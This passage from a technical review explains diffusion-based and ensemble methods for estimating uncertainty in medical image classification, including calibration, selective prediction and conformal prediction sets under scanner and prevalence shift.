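where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each entry, and β_t rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Each step shrinks what remains of the label, moves the vector a little towards the classifier's guess and adds some noise. The program doesn't have to go through the steps one at a time, because they combine into a single formula:

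y_t = √ᾱ_t · y_0 + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · f(x) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. At step 250, √ᾱ_t is 0.72 and the noise has a weight of 0.69. With the true label (1, 0), the guess (0.7, 0.3) and a noise draw of (−0.5, 0.8), the result is (0.57, 0.63), which no longer shows that the patient is sick. By step 1,000 the weight on the true label is only 0.006, and the result is essentially noise centred on the classifier's guess, f(x). Han and colleagues centred the noise there, rather than on zero as image generators usually do, so that sampling could start from the classifier's guess.

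A network ε_θ then receives the noisy label, the image, the guess and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is

‖ε − ε_θ(x, y_t, f(x), t)‖²

Predicting the noise indirectly predicts the label, because the combined formula can be solved for y_0 once ε is known. In the example, a perfect noise prediction recovers the label (1, 0) exactly, while a prediction of (−0.3, 0.6) gives (0.81, 0.19).

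### From noise to a candidate

A new patient has no label, so the program draws y_1000 from a normal distribution around f(x) and works backwards. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program uses this prediction to solve for an estimated label. It then forms y_{t−1} as a weighted sum of that estimate, the current vector and the classifier's guess, plus a little fresh noise. Early estimates are poor because the vector contains almost no information about the label, but their weight is only about 0.0001 on the first step. The weight grows to about 0.55 on the second-to-last step, and the last step returns the estimate itself.

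The entries of the result need not lie between 0 and 1 or add up to 1, so a candidate could be (1.08, −0.05). Han and colleagues allow this. They treat each label vector as a "class prototype", a target point in ordinary space, and convert the candidates to probabilities afterwards.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier that CARD started from was right on 90.39% of test images. A majority vote over CARD's candidates was right on 90.93%, averaged over ten runs, which is a small gain of 0.54 percentage points.

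The benefit of sampling is easy to overstate for diagnoses. Han and colleagues motivate sampling with the example of predicting testosterone for a person whose sex is missing from the record. The likely level has two peaks, and the average falls between them, where few people are. Sampling would reveal both peaks, but a model that outputs only the average would not. Shen and colleagues argue that models with a fixed form of output may miss the complexity of medical data. For a label that is either "sick" or "healthy", however, one probability describes the whole distribution, and an ordinary softmax can output any probability. If diffusion improves such a classifier, the improvement has to come from something other than a more flexible output, perhaps the training loss, averaging over candidates or the information in their spread.

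Han and colleagues designed CARD's sampling to recover aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The network's weights are fixed after training, so two candidates for the same image differ only because the noise differed. The spread of candidates does not necessarily widen when the image comes from an unfamiliar scanner.

### Medical versions with two views of the image

*DiffMIC* (2023) adapted label diffusion to medical images and claims to be the first diffusion model for general medical image classification. It guides the denoising with features from both the whole image and smaller patches, since a lesion may fill only a small part of a scan. An additional term in the training loss encourages features that the two views share. This term is based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions. The tests covered placental maturity, skin lesions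 and diabetic damage to the retina. The review *Computationally Efficient Diffusion Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) says the method is meant to reduce the effect of unwanted noise in low-contrast images.

Uliana and Krohling have since tested label diffusion on new data in *Diffusion models applied to skin and oral cancer classification* (2025). They report a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for separating cancerous from non-cancerous skin lesions and 0.65 for sorting lesions into six classes, and they call these results competitive with conventional networks. The results support using label diffusion as a classifier, but competitive accuracy alone is no reason to prefer it to a simpler model.

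### LaDiNE's five members

Shen and colleagues' LaDiNE (latent-guided diffusion nested-ensembles) is the most explicit attempt to make label diffusion robust to changes in images. It combines five label-diffusion models, each guided by features from a different depth of one network.

That network is a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks, which mix information between patches. Normally the last block's output determines the diagnosis. Shen and colleagues altered images in four ways (noise, lower resolution, lower contrast and adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to fool a model) and measured how far each block's output moved from its output for the original image. The early blocks' outputs moved least in all four cases, so the team took its features from those blocks instead of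 the last one.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. They measured plain Euclidean distance, which also grows if the lists in deeper blocks simply contain larger numbers. Small movement is also useful only if the features still separate sick patients from healthy ones. A block with the same output for every image would not move at all. Shen and colleagues recognise this second problem as a trade-off between stable and informative features, and compared models that used between three and seven blocks:

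| Blocks used | Accuracy, chest X-rays | Accuracy, skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.47% | 87.84% |
| 4 | 98.63% | 91.24% |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.18% |
| 6 | 97.59% | 92.40% |
| 7 | 98.31% | 92.14% |

Five blocks worked best for both tasks. The accuracies with five blocks match the model's accuracies on unaltered test images, so the comparison appears to use clean images. The best number for damaged images could be different.

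Training has three stages. The first trains the whole transformer on labelled images in the usual way, after which its weights stay fixed. In the second, a small *mapping network* for each of the first five blocks learns to turn that block's output into a vector z_k with one number per diagnosis. Each mapping network is trained as a separate classifier, so z_k is a set of logits based only on features up to block k.

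The third stage trains one diffusion model per block, with the transformer and the mapping networks fixed. The forward step has the same form as CARD's, with α_t = 1 − β_t:

y_t = √α_t · y_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) · (z_k + Enc(x)) + √β_t · ε

The difference is in the centre of the noise. CARD uses the output of a finished classifier, and LaDiNE uses z_k plus Enc(x), a second vector of the same length that a small encoder computes directly from the image. The loss is again the squared error in the predicted noise, averaged over training images, steps and noise draws:

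E ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, z_k, x, t)‖²

The image therefore reaches each diffusion model by two routes. Only one goes through the early blocks, so damage to the image can still affect the answer through the other. The published sampling procedure differs slightly from the training formula because it draws the starting noise around z_k alone, while the forward steps end around z_k + Enc(x). The mismatch is probably harmless if Enc(x) is small.

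For a new image, each of the five diffusion models produces 20 candidates, which makes 100. With M = 20 and K = 5, the program averages them with equal weight:

ȳ = (1 / MK) · sum over all m and k of y_{k,m}

If 80 candidates are close to (1, 0) and 20 are close to (0, 1), the average is about (0.8, 0.2).

All 100 candidates depend on the same transformer and training images, so the five members are much less independent than five separately trained models would be. An error in the first block's output passes to every member. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that LaDiNE's performance is slightly more sensitive to the random initial weights than that of other methods.

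### Turning the average into a probability

LaDiNE converts the average with a formula taken from CARD. Writing ȳ_a for the entry of diagnosis a,

Pr(a) = exp(−(ȳ_a − 1)² / ι) / sum over all diagnoses i of exp(−(ȳ_i − 1)² / ι)

The closer an entry is to 1, the higher the probability of that diagnosis. The constant ι (iota) controls how sharply the probabilities differ. LaDiNE averages the candidates before applying the formula, whereas CARD applies the same formula to each candidate and then takes a vote.

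For the average (0.8, 0.2), the squared distances from 1 are 0.04 and 0.64. Shen and colleagues set ι to 0.1737 for chest X-rays, and dividing the squared distances by ι gives 0.23 and 3.68. The exponentials of the negatives of these values are 0.794 and 0.025, so the first diagnosis has a probability of 0.794/(0.794 + 0.025), or about 97%. For skin photographs, ι is 0.3162, and the same average gives the first diagnosis a probability of about 87%.

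Both figures differ from 80%, the share of candidates that show tuberculosis. If the candidates were perfect draws from the true distribution of labels for this image, 80% of them would show tuberculosis exactly when 80% of such patients had it. Their average would already be a calibrated probability, and converting it to 97% would make it miscalibrated. The conversion can be right only because real candidates are imperfect draws, in which case ι calibrates the probability much as the single constant does in temperature scaling.

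Shen and colleagues chose ι by searching for the value that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on validation images held back from the original data, without artificial damage. When all the candidates agree and their average is (1, 0), the X-ray setting gives a confidence of 99.7% and the skin setting 95.9%. These are close to the model's accuracies on clean test images, 99.90% and 94.18%, as one would expect from such a search.

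Nothing ensures that ι still gives calibrated confidence when images change. If noise lowers the model's accuracy to 70% among scans with an average of (0.8, 0.2), the formula still outputs 97% for them. The confidence falls only if the candidates differ more from one another, and they must differ enough to match the loss of accuracy. They did not in the paper's own test, where the ECE on chest X-rays rose from 0.0030 to 0.1960 under heavy noise. Refitting ι on images from the hospital that will use the model might help, but this requires labelled cases from that hospital.

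### Whether Gaussian noise suits probabilities

Wu and Gao (2026), in *Simplex-Aligned Diffusion with Cross-Granularity Interaction for Robust Medical Image Classification*, object to adding Gaussian noise to a list of probabilities. Each probability must be between 0 and 1, and together they must sum to 1. The set of all such lists is called a simplex. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so adding it to (1, 0) can easily give (1.6, −0.4). Wu and Gao argue that this mismatch pushes predictions into invalid regions and is a primary source of unreliable and overconfident models.

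The diffusion model adds noise to logits rather than probabilities because logits can take any value. With two diagnoses, the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) correspond to a log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Adding noise of −3 gives −0.80, which converts back to (0.31, 0.69). However large the noise, the converted values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

A label that expresses complete certainty, such as (1, 0), has infinite log-odds, so one has to soften it first, for example to (0.99, 0.01), whose log-odds are 4.6. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijections for Categorical Flow Matching* (Williams, Yeom-Song et al., 2026) addresses the same problem for generative models in general. Its method maps the inside of the simplex, without its edges and corners, onto unbounded space and back. Exact labels lie at the corners, so the method first spreads each label over nearby points with a Dirichlet distribution,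 a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, in a way that still allows the original label to be recovered exactly.

Values outside the range 0 to 1 are not errors in themselves, since Han and colleagues never claimed that a noisy label was a probability, and their conversion always returns valid probabilities. But the conversion can rank such values wrongly. It measures distance from 1 in both directions, so it treats an entry of 1.5 the same as 0.5. It would assign a candidate of (1.5, 0.6) to the second diagnosis, even though the first has by far the larger entry. Averaging 100 candidates makes such cases rarer. The need to choose ι, which strongly affects the confidence, is probably the greater weakness. A model that works in logit space can avoid this choice by using the softmax.

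Wu and Gao report a lower ECE and better resistance to noise and blur than earlier methods on retinal and skin images. Their model also adds a transformer module that relates the whole image to its parts, a more elaborate version of the idea in *DiffMIC*. The improvement could come from this module or from the change in noise, so it doesn't by itself confirm that Gaussian noise on probabilities made earlier methods overconfident.

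Another way to stay within bounds is discrete diffusion, which replaces Gaussian noise with random changes to the label. With three diagnoses, replacing the label with a random choice of the three half the time turns the probabilities (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) into (0.57, 0.22, 0.22), and enough noise makes all three equal. *Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (2025) applies this to image classification and describes itself as the first discrete diffusion framework designed for this task. The model can work on either the list of probabilities or single labels, which lets a developer trade memory against computing time.

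*Just Y-Prediction* trains the network to predict the label itself at each step instead of the noise. The method aims to learn correctly from training sets in which some labels are wrong. This matters in medicine, where readers often disagree, but the method does not address changes in the images.

### Diagnosis by reconstruction

Label diffusion directly estimates p(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis given an image. The second family estimates p(x|y), the probability of an image given a diagnosis, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate p(y|x). Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) tested this second approach on medical images in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*.

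They first train a diffusion model to generate images for a stated diagnosis. To classify a new skin photograph, the program adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise twice, once with "melanoma" as the stated diagnosis and once with "benign". The diagnosis that gives the smaller reconstruction error is the better fit. For diagnosis c and N noise draws, the average error is

E_c = (1/N) · sum over k of ‖x − x̂(α_k x + σ_k ε_k, c)‖²

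where x̂ is the reconstruction, and α_k and σ_k set how much of the image and how much noise go into draw k. Each diagnosis faces the same noise draws, which makes the comparison fairer. If the diagnoses are equally common,

p(c|x) ≈ exp(−E_c) / sum over all diagnoses j of exp(−E_j)

The formula as printed in the paper lacks the minus signs, but the authors apply the rule correctly, choosing the smallest error.

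Favero and colleagues found that voting worked better than this average. Each of 501 noise draws counts as one vote for the diagnosis with the smaller error. Voting probably works better because reconstructions from very noisy images have large errors, which can dominate an average. Suppose three draws give errors of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.300 for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.012, 0.023 and 0.280 for a healthy chest. The average errors are 0.110 and 0.105, so averaging picks "healthy", but voting picks effusion by two to one.

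The votes also supply the uncertainty score. If a share p of them goes to one of two diagnoses, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of the votes is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A 90% majority gives 0.47, and a 55% majority gives 0.99. The vote share p is not a calibrated probability, because all 501 votes come from one image and one network, and draws too noisy to show any disease still count as full votes.

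The researchers trained and tested on two balanced collections, 20,404 chest X-rays from CheXpert (pleural effusion or no finding) and 10,212 skin photographs from ISIC (melanoma or not), with a tenth of each held back for testing. The table gives a selection of their accuracies:

| Model | Type | CheXpert | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional network | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 85.1% | 94.8% |
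| Swin-B | transformer | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| DiT-B/4 | diffusion, trained from scratch | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| UNet | diffusion, trained from scratch | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, further trained on these images | diffusion | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, as released | diffusion | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Favero and colleagues call the diffusion classifiers competitive, which is fair for skin photographs. There, Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, came within about a point of the best conventional model after further training, on roughly 1,000 test images. On chest X-rays, the best diffusion classifier matched the transformers but was 5.5 points behind ResNet-50, a gap too large to attribute to chance on about 2,000 images. Only the conventional models were trained with augmentation, using rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. The released version of Stable Diffusion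 did no better than guessing, so it needed medical training data to make these diagnoses.

The uncertainty score was good at flagging likely errors. After the researchers set aside the 45% of images with the most uncertain votes, the further-trained Stable Diffusion correctly classified all the remaining skin photographs and 95% of the remaining X-rays. By rough arithmetic, about 250 of the model's roughly 300 X-ray errors were among the images set aside. But clinicians would still have to read nearly half the images. The paper reports this filtering only for the diffusion classifiers, so it doesn't show that the score flags errors better than a conventional model's confidence would.

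The test images came from the same collections as the training images. On images from an unfamiliar scanner, the model might reconstruct poorly under every diagnosis, which would be a useful warning. The vote discards that information because it records only which error was smaller. The method also assumes that all diagnoses are equally common, as they are in these collections. For screening, where few people are sick, a developer would have to multiply each p(x|c) by how common the diagnosis is.

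Unlike label diffusion, this method can show which image features the model associates with a diagnosis. The program adds moderate noise to an X-ray with an effusion, then removes the noise with "healthy" as the stated diagnosis. Comparing the result with the original shows what changed. The researchers strengthened the effect with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's output with a stated diagnosis and its output without one. In their example, the signs of disease in both lungs faded. Such a comparison may reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a marking on the film.

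### Computing cost

LaDiNE takes 98.23 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, which is about 180 times as long as the 0.54 milliseconds a plain vision transformer takes. It is slower because it generates 100 candidates in 1,000 steps each, which requires 100,000 passes through a small network. Denoising a whole image instead of a vector of two numbers would take far longer. The reported time works out to about a microsecond per pass, which is very short for such a processor, so it may be an average over many images processed together. In that case, a single image could take longer.

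Reconstruction takes more computing time because every pass processes an entire image. Favero and colleagues report 3.72 seconds per image on the same type of processor, with 501 noise draws and two diagnoses. The number of passes also grows with the number of diagnoses.

Whether the computing time matters depends on the task. A hospital with 1,000 X-rays a day would need about a minute and a half of computing with LaDiNE or about an hour with reconstruction, and either is manageable. Tissue slides take longer because programs usually cut each one into thousands of small images. For 10,000 of these images, the transformer would take about five seconds, LaDiNE 16 minutes and reconstruction more than ten hours.

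To shorten these times, Shen and colleagues suggest running the five members in parallel and using denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), which sample in fewer steps. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) gives the mathematics for using DDIM with CARD. The amount of fresh noise added at each step is adjustable, and one setting reproduces the original CARD procedure. With no fresh noise, candidates differ only through their starting noise. A faster sampler might therefore change how much the candidates disagree, so developers would need to refit ι and recheck the uncertainty scores after switching to one.

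## How ensembles, uncertainty scores and prediction sets work

An ordinary network gives one list of probabilities per image, and a confidence of 0.9 may reflect clear signs of disease or an accident of training. Comparing several answers for the same image can help distinguish these two cases. Diffusion models produce several answers by sampling, and ordinary classifiers can produce them in other ways. A program can combine the answers into an uncertainty score and refer doubtful images to a clinician. Another approach gives a set of diagnoses, instead of just one, that contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate.

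### Getting several answers from ordinary networks

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks, usually of the same design, that developers train separately on the same images. The networks start from different random weights and receive the images in different orders, so they end up with different weights. To make a prediction, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities.

Chance differences in training can greatly change a model's score for an individual patient. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained a well-known chest X-ray model 50 times with the same starting weights, settings and 78,468 training images, changing only the order of the images. One X-ray's pneumonia score ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all scores in the test set. Across all X-rays and findings, an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart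 on average. The AUROC hardly changed, and for pneumonia it stayed within a range of 0.023 for nearly all 50 models.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets several answers from a single network. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal units to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 30 times, they get 30 slightly different answers while training only one network. Bisbal, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning*, caution that the resulting uncertainty depends on the share of units dropped, the layers involved and the sampling method.

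*Test-time augmentation* runs the same network on several altered copies of a patient's image. Bisbal and colleagues chose it for a program that labels nine brain arteries, because it works with any network and needs no retraining. They made seven copies of each scan's vessel outline, rotated by up to 18 degrees and shifted by up to five voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The program labelled each copy and moved the result back to the original position. It then took the most frequent label at each point as the answer and the standard deviation across the copies as the uncertainty score.

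A score based on the spread of predictions across altered copies of an image measures only sensitivity to those alterations. Bisbal and colleagues also trained with the same ranges of rotation and shift, which teaches a network to give the same answer for every copy. A small spread is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

### When averaging helps

Averaging removes only the errors on which the networks differ. Write the error of network k on one image as b + e_k, where b is common to all the networks and e_k belongs to that network alone. If the e_k are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average of K networks has an expected squared error of

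b² + σ²/K

With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.05 for one network and 0.041 for the average of ten. Averaging more networks cannot reduce it below 0.04.

The X-ray experiment fits the second term of this formula well. For each film, Zech and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the retrained models' predictions by their mean. This ratio averaged 0.543. Averaging ten models should shrink independent variation by a factor of √10, to 0.172, and they found 0.169, so averaging removed about as much of the chance variation as it could. Comparing retrained models cannot detect b, because an error that all of them share causes no variation.

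A new scanner can make b much larger. Suppose every training image came from a sharp scanner and fine speckle appeared mostly in diseased lungs. All the networks may then learn to treat speckle as a sign of disease. If they do, they will all overstate the risk on images from a grainier scanner, and their agreement will look like certainty.

Results from Shen and colleagues are indirect evidence that the members of an ensemble can fail on the same images. Under heavy artificial noise, their deep ensemble scored exactly 50% in every run on a chest X-ray test with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A model gets that score if it gives every patient the same diagnosis. If the members had erred on different images, averaging their predictions would probably have kept some of their accuracy.

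### Entropy and disagreement

Entropy can summarise the averaged probabilities in the same way as it summarises votes. If p̄_a is the average probability of diagnosis a, the *predictive entropy* is

H(p̄) = − sum over diagnoses a of p̄_a log₂ p̄_a

It splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = average over members k of H(p_k) + disagreement

The average member entropy is high when the individual networks are unsure. The disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, is zero when all the members give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. Here are three groups of five networks that estimate the probability of disease for one image:

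| The five probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from every network | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 from two, 0.95 from three | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 from every network | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The averages, 0.50 and 0.59, and the predictive entropies are similar in the two cases, but the sources of uncertainty differ. The image itself may be ambiguous when every network outputs 0.5. If the networks are confident but disagree, the training data probably did not contain enough information to determine how to read such an image. Researchers therefore often estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between them.

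Disagreement between networks corresponds only loosely to how unfamiliar an image is. Five networks may all output 0.02 because the patient is healthy, or because none of them can detect the patient's disease on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Both scores are low in either case. Low disagreement is good evidence that an image is familiar only if unfamiliar images reliably make the networks disagree, which may not happen when the networks share the same design and training images.

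### Measuring the spread of diffusion candidates

Diffusion candidates can contain entries below 0 or above 1, for which entropy has no meaning. Shen and colleagues instead used two measures of spread. For each diagnosis a, they collected the entries for that diagnosis from all 100 candidates into a list S_a. The *class-wise prediction interval width* (CPIW), which Han and colleagues introduced with CARD, is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the list:

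CPIW_a = Q_97.5(S_a) − Q_2.5(S_a)

The *class-wise normalised prediction variance* (CNPV) is four times the variance:

CNPV_a = average over i of 4(y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is one entry from the list and ȳ is the average of all the entries. Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so multiplying by four makes the maximum 1. Both measures are 0 when all the candidates agree.

CPIW distinguishes poorly between levels of disagreement when candidates lie close to 0 or 1. If 98 candidates are at 1 and two are at 0, CPIW is 0 because the two fall outside the percentile range it measures. If five of the 100 are at 0, CPIW is already 1, the same as for an even split. CNPV rises more gradually, from 0.08 with two candidates at 0 to 0.19 with five and 1 with fifty.

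But for such candidates, CNPV may add no information beyond their average. If a share p of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0, the average is p and CNPV is 4p(1 − p), so sorting images by CNPV gives the same order as sorting them by how close the average is to 0.5. CNPV can add information only when candidates take intermediate values.

Both measures also pool the five members of LaDiNE. CNPV is 0.64 if four members give 1 in all their candidates and the fifth gives 0 in all of its own, but also if every member splits its candidates 16 to 4. Variance, like entropy, can be divided into an average within members and a spread between them, so a developer could report the two parts separately.

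### Temperature scaling

None of these scores is a probability that the diagnosis is wrong. Temperature scaling adjusts the model's stated probabilities by dividing every logit by one constant, T. The best T gives the lowest loss on the held-back images. Suppose a two-way classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on every held-back image but is right on only 80% of them. The log-odds are 2.94 for 0.95 and 1.39 for 0.80, so the best T is 2.94/1.39, or 2.12. Dividing by this T lowers the confidence to 0.80, though images from a new scanner may need a different T.

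When a model chooses between two diagnoses, dividing by T never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, so it can correct the probabilities over a group without making the errors any easier to pick out. Developers of an ensemble should fit T to the averaged output, because averaging already lowers the confidence wherever members disagree.

### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

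In *selective prediction*, the model answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold, and a clinician reads the other cases. Each threshold determines the share of cases the model answers and its error rate on them. Plotting the error rate against the share answered shows how well the score identifies the cases the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, an error rate of 10%. If it answers only the 500 cases with the highest confidence, it makes 5 errors, or 1%. If it answers the top 800, it makes 26 errors, or 3.3%. If the confidence score were unrelated to the errors, the rate would stay near 10% however many cases the model answered. With a perfect score, the rate would stay at zero until the model answered more than 90% of the cases.

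Developers can sort the cases by any of the scores above, the simplest being the confidence of a single network. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) use this score in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* and cite comparisons in which more elaborate methods did not consistently outperform it over a range of tasks. An ensemble may still be worth using for its accuracy, but its uncertainty score is worth using only if it produces a better curve than a single network's confidence.

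A threshold that works on a few hundred images may owe something to luck. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a procedure that chooses a confidence threshold λ so that

P(diagnosis correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where 1 − α is the accuracy that developers want. The procedure may fail with a small probability δ, which they also choose. It needs labelled calibration images, sometimes a great many. On patches of lymph-node tissue, where the network was 97.6% accurate, a calibration set of 1,000 would contain only about 24 errors. Once the procedure rejected more than 40% of the patches, it could not guarantee any further gain in accuracy without far more calibration images.

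Raising the threshold leaves fewer answered images for estimating accuracy, so the guaranteed accuracy eventually falls even if the true accuracy keeps rising. For example, if the model makes no errors on 100 answered images, its true error rate could still be 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Prediction sets with a chosen rate

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses. An easy photograph might get {melanoma}, and a harder one {melanoma, benign mole}. The method works with any trained model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version.

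Developers set aside n labelled calibration cases that the model did not meet in training. For each one they compute a score from the probability f that the model gave to the correct diagnosis:

s_i = 1 − f(x_i)_{y_i}

A high score means the model gave the right diagnosis a low probability. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold q for a target rate of 1 − α is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − q.

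With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.70, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30 enters the set. A photograph with probabilities of 0.48 for melanoma, 0.40 for a benign mole and 0.12 for keratosis gets {melanoma, benign mole}. One with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for the same diagnoses gets {melanoma}.

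The guarantee assumes that the new patient is drawn in the same way as the 99 calibration patients. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the set contains the correct diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

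A stricter target requires more cases. For a 99% target, the rule uses the 99th smallest of 99 scores. With only 98 cases, it still requires a 99th score, which does not exist, so the method must include every possible diagnosis.

Many medical studies use a different score, called *adaptive prediction sets*, which adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to include the right diagnosis too rarely for hard groups and too often for easy ones. The adaptive score was designed to reduce this imbalance.

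### What the rate does and does not promise

*Coverage* is the share of patients whose set contains the correct diagnosis. The guarantee concerns average coverage over repeated draws of calibration cases and new patients, so coverage with any one calibration set may be above or below the target. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of long-run coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 cases and about 1 point for sets of 999. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that coverage in real use can fall below the target, especially when a method uses its data inefficiently.

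Average coverage can also hide large differences between groups of patients. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, the overall figure is 90.5%, and the clinic meets its target. In their own experiment with seven skin conditions, overall coverage was also on target, but it was above the target for common moles and below it for melanoma and every other condition.

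Calibrating separately for each group or diagnosis can fix this, but each one needs enough labelled cases. At a 90% coverage target, that means at least nine to set a threshold at all and many more for a stable one. Splitting the data by skin colour, sex and seven conditions leaves some combinations with almost no cases.

Prediction sets are also coarse when there are few possible diagnoses. A two-way test can output only "sick", "healthy" or both. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two models that both reach 90% coverage. One gives a single correct diagnosis to 80% of patients, both diagnoses to 10% and a single wrong diagnosis to 10%. The other gives both diagnoses to 90% and a single wrong diagnosis to 10%, so every definite answer is wrong. For the same reason, keeping only the cases with one diagnosis in the set cannot replace selective prediction. Predictions for those cases are often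 more accurate in practice, but the method does not control their accuracy.

### Making the sets smaller

Test-time augmentation can shrink prediction sets. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, the paper behind a 2025 MIT report, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a network's logits for altered copies of an image before calibrating. They used 20% of their labelled images to learn how to weight each alteration and the rest to set the threshold, because using the same images for both could have broken the coverage guarantee.

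The average prediction set for photographs in 1,000 classes shrank from 37.8 classes to 31.2 at a 99% coverage target, and from 2.5 to 2.3 at a 90% target. Across the experiments, the sets were 10 to 14% smaller on average, without losing coverage. Contrast changes and shifts were consistently useful, while blurring and shearing got no weight.

These results may not carry over to diagnosis. The photographs showed everyday objects, plants, animals and birds, not medical images. Most of the gain came from moving the correct class up from very low ranks, for example from 200th to 100th, and a test with two or seven diagnoses has no ranks that low. The top answer was corrected in only 3% of the cases where the set shrank. The gains were also inconsistent on the bird photographs, and Shanmugam and colleagues suspect that 2,827 labelled images were too few. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated with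 even fewer, 500 and 1,000.

### When new images break the guarantee

The argument about 100 equally likely places requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. A new scanner breaks this condition. If its noise lowers the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis, new scores tend to rank high, and more than 10% of them exceed the threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of methods for brain networks, notes that large multi-centre collections systematically violate exchangeability because magnet strength, manufacturers' scanning sequences and patient populations differ.

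A change in how common the diseases are can lower coverage, even if the images of each disease look the same. For example, if the prediction sets cover 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas, overall coverage is 90% when four in five patients have moles and the rest have melanomas, but 82.5% when the two are equally common. Mehrtens and colleagues confirmed this loss by resampling their tissue images to a different mix.

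For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, propose weighting the calibration cases by how typical they are of the new site:

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_cal(x)

Here p_cal and p_test are the distributions of images among the calibration cases and at the new site. Suppose grainy images make up 10% of the calibration cases and 55% of the images at the new hospital. Each grainy case gets a weight of 0.55/0.10, or 5.5, and each non-grainy case gets 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. The threshold becomes the score at which the accumulated weight reaches the target share of the total. The total includes the new image's weight, which is assigned to a score of infinity. If that weight is large enough, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every diagnosis, which is sensible because the calibration cases barely represent such an image.

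Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a 90% target and an artificial shift. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the threshold. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

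(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For 100 calibration cases with the weights above, it gives about 31.

That test used the true weights, which a hospital would not have. A hospital can estimate them from unlabelled images, but this is hard because a scan has many thousands of pixels. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for measuring structures on medical scans, uses weighted conformal prediction and acknowledges that the guarantee is only approximate when the weights are estimated. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns of dramatic failures when the weights are unbounded or have to be learned. It proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly more than the desired coverage.

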